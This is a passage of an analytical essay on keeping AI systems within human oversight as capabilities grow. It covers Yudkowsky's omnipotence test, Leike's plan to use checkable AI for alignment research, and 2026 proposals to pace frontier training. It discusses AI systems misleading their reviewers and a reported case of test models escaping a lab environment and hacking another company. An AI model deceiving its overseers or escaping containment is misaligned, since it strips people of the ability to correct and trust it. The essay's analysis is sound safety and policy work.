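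A developer would also have trouble confirming that a design passed, because nobody can give a system unlimited power and watch what it does. A system with harmless aims may behave the same in every test as one with harmful aims that has had no opportunity to do harm, so the developer would need a proof about the system's aims or a reliable way to inspect them.

One reply is that the omnipotence test is useful even for a design that fails it, because it shows which limits the design depends on. Yudkowsky also accepts precautions based on estimates of a system's real powers, such as putting the computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence. A developer who has no design that passes the test has only these precautions, and so still relies on measured limits.

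### Using systems that people can still check

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem and may not have to. They could instead build what he called a minimal viable product, a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. Its answers wouldn't have to include everything it had learned, as long as it was sometimes helpful.

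OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, describes a team that aimed to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but other researchers have continued the approach. Its main attraction is that people only have to align the next system, with help from the last, and never have to align one vastly smarter than themselves. The chains of overseers described earlier work similarly.

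The plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research, as Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He has asked what the best of a million AI-generated research ideas would look like, but finding it depends on how well reviewers can tell good ideas from bad ones. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of good ideas and 1 per cent of bad ones. From a million ideas, they would accept 900 good ones and 9,990 bad ones, so only about 8 per cent of the accepted ideas would be good. Generating more ideas wouldn't change that percentage, but if reviewers accepted only one bad idea in 10,000, about 90 per cent of the accepted ideas would be good.

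Reviewers are likely to do worst on the questions that matter most. If a system proposes a better way to catch flaws in code, they can plant some flaws and count how many it catches. If it claims that a training method will still work on a much more capable model, they can't test the claim until that model exists. A system could most easily mislead them about claims like this. The evidence on models' research judgement is not reassuring either, since METR's staff found that none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems were useful.

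Leike answers that people who can't recognise a good alignment proposal, even with AI help, couldn't adopt one from a human researcher either. This is a good reply for honest mistakes, but it is weaker for deliberate deception. Human researchers rarely write proposals designed to deceive their reviewers, and they don't produce proposals in the numbers an AI could.

The plan also needs a period when systems can help but cannot yet mislead the people checking them. Suppose systems become useful for alignment research at a time horizon of 50 hours and can mislead their checkers at 200 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the period lasts eight months. If AI help with AI research cuts the doubling time to two months, the period lasts four months. If systems can mislead their checkers before they become useful, there is no such period.

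Leike acknowledged a version of this danger. Most of the time spent on alignment experiments goes to work much like other machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. He expected companies to automate AI research anyway, in which case his plan wouldn't change the overall pace much.

### Choosing how fast the adversary improves

A cipher's designer can't control how fast codebreakers improve, but an AI developer can decide when to train the next model, whether to release it, and whether to let it help build its successor. As long as the developer keeps to those decisions, it has an absolute bound on the system's ability.

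In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), the statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

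Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He gave the incident OpenAI had disclosed as one of his reasons, arguing that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. Like Yudkowsky, Amodei asks what a system would do if it had the same aims and more power, but he concludes that developers should delay the extra power while they work on the aims.

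He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Both leading companies slowed down. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). By the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, as reported in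 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that no safety incident prompted the postponement and that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues.

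### Two kinds of limit

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a proposal for common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to develop later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* explains that companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait, which would give Leike's approach a head start on each new model. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment.

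A rough calculation shows how much time such waits could gain. Suppose each model takes six months to build, needs help from the previous one, and has all work on it stop while the company waits. Suppose too that the time horizon would double every four months without a wait.

| Wait before using a new model | Time between models | Doubling time | An eightfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 days | 4.0 months | 12.0 months |
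| 14 days | 196 days | 4.3 months | 12.9 months |
| 60 days | 242 days | 5.3 months | 16.0 months |
| 90 days | 272 days | 6.0 months | 17.9 months |

The real gains would probably be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait. Even on these assumptions, growth stays exponential, and a longer wait only lengthens its timetable in proportion. A single delay has a smaller effect. If the horizon doubles every four months, delaying a model by six weeks postpones a 1.3-fold increase.

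OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

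OpenAI would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers can calculate perplexity precisely, but it doesn't measure the gap between the model and its overseers. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in what they can do, because later training and tools add abilities. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, but somebody would still have to work out which score means that people can no longer supervise the model.

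### Rivals and enforcement

A company that slows down limits only its own models. If a rival continues, it may soon have the most capable system in the world, and the delay will have gained less time than it seemed to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "substantial", since the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

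This is why Amodei wants binding rules for every frontier company and controls on advanced chip exports to China. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed his September essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI development. Some signers of the July statement also had doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one in a crisis.

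In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan give a similar answer to the objection. They think the United States should prepare now with policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated, and leave open whether to slow down.

Even an agreed limit has to be enforceable. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, replied to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has released a model. But a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which the waiting period is meant to prevent. The exemption for safety work makes violations harder to identify, because much alignment research resembles other AI research.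 For example, code that runs safety experiments faster may also speed up ordinary training.

Amodei's remedy is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but says that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. These are reasons to strengthen inspection, but until that happens, the reliability of a policy limit depends on companies reporting honestly about themselves.

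### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

These approaches depend on different assumptions about the capability gap, and developers could test some of them.

| Approach | What it assumes about the gap | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Design for unlimited ability | Nothing, if the system's aims are safe | A harmful action that the system would take if it had more power |
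| Use current systems to align later ones | Systems become useful before they can mislead their checkers | Reviewers miss flaws deliberately planted in AI-written alignment research |
| Slow the growth in ability | The gap grows slowly enough for safety work to keep up | The gap widens despite the delays, or a rival passes the limit |

Planting flaws would be the most direct test of Leike's plan. A developer could repeat the test with each new model and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them. The test would still underestimate the danger if the models that planted the flaws weren't really trying to hide them.

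Leike and Amodei also assume that lessons from today's models will apply to stronger ones. Developers can test this by settling on a safety method with one model and then trying it unchanged on the next. Repeated success would support the assumption, though someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could reply that the dangerous failures will appear only when a system has enough power to benefit from them. ARC's example lends that reply some support, because an honest system and one that imitates people's answers behave identically until the system knows more than its overseers can see.

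Some of the disagreement is about what people should want. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, so it wants limits on ability however good alignment becomes. Yudkowsky's test is whether a system would do harm, so a system could pass it and still leave people with less say over their future than OpenAI would accept. Amodei says stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.
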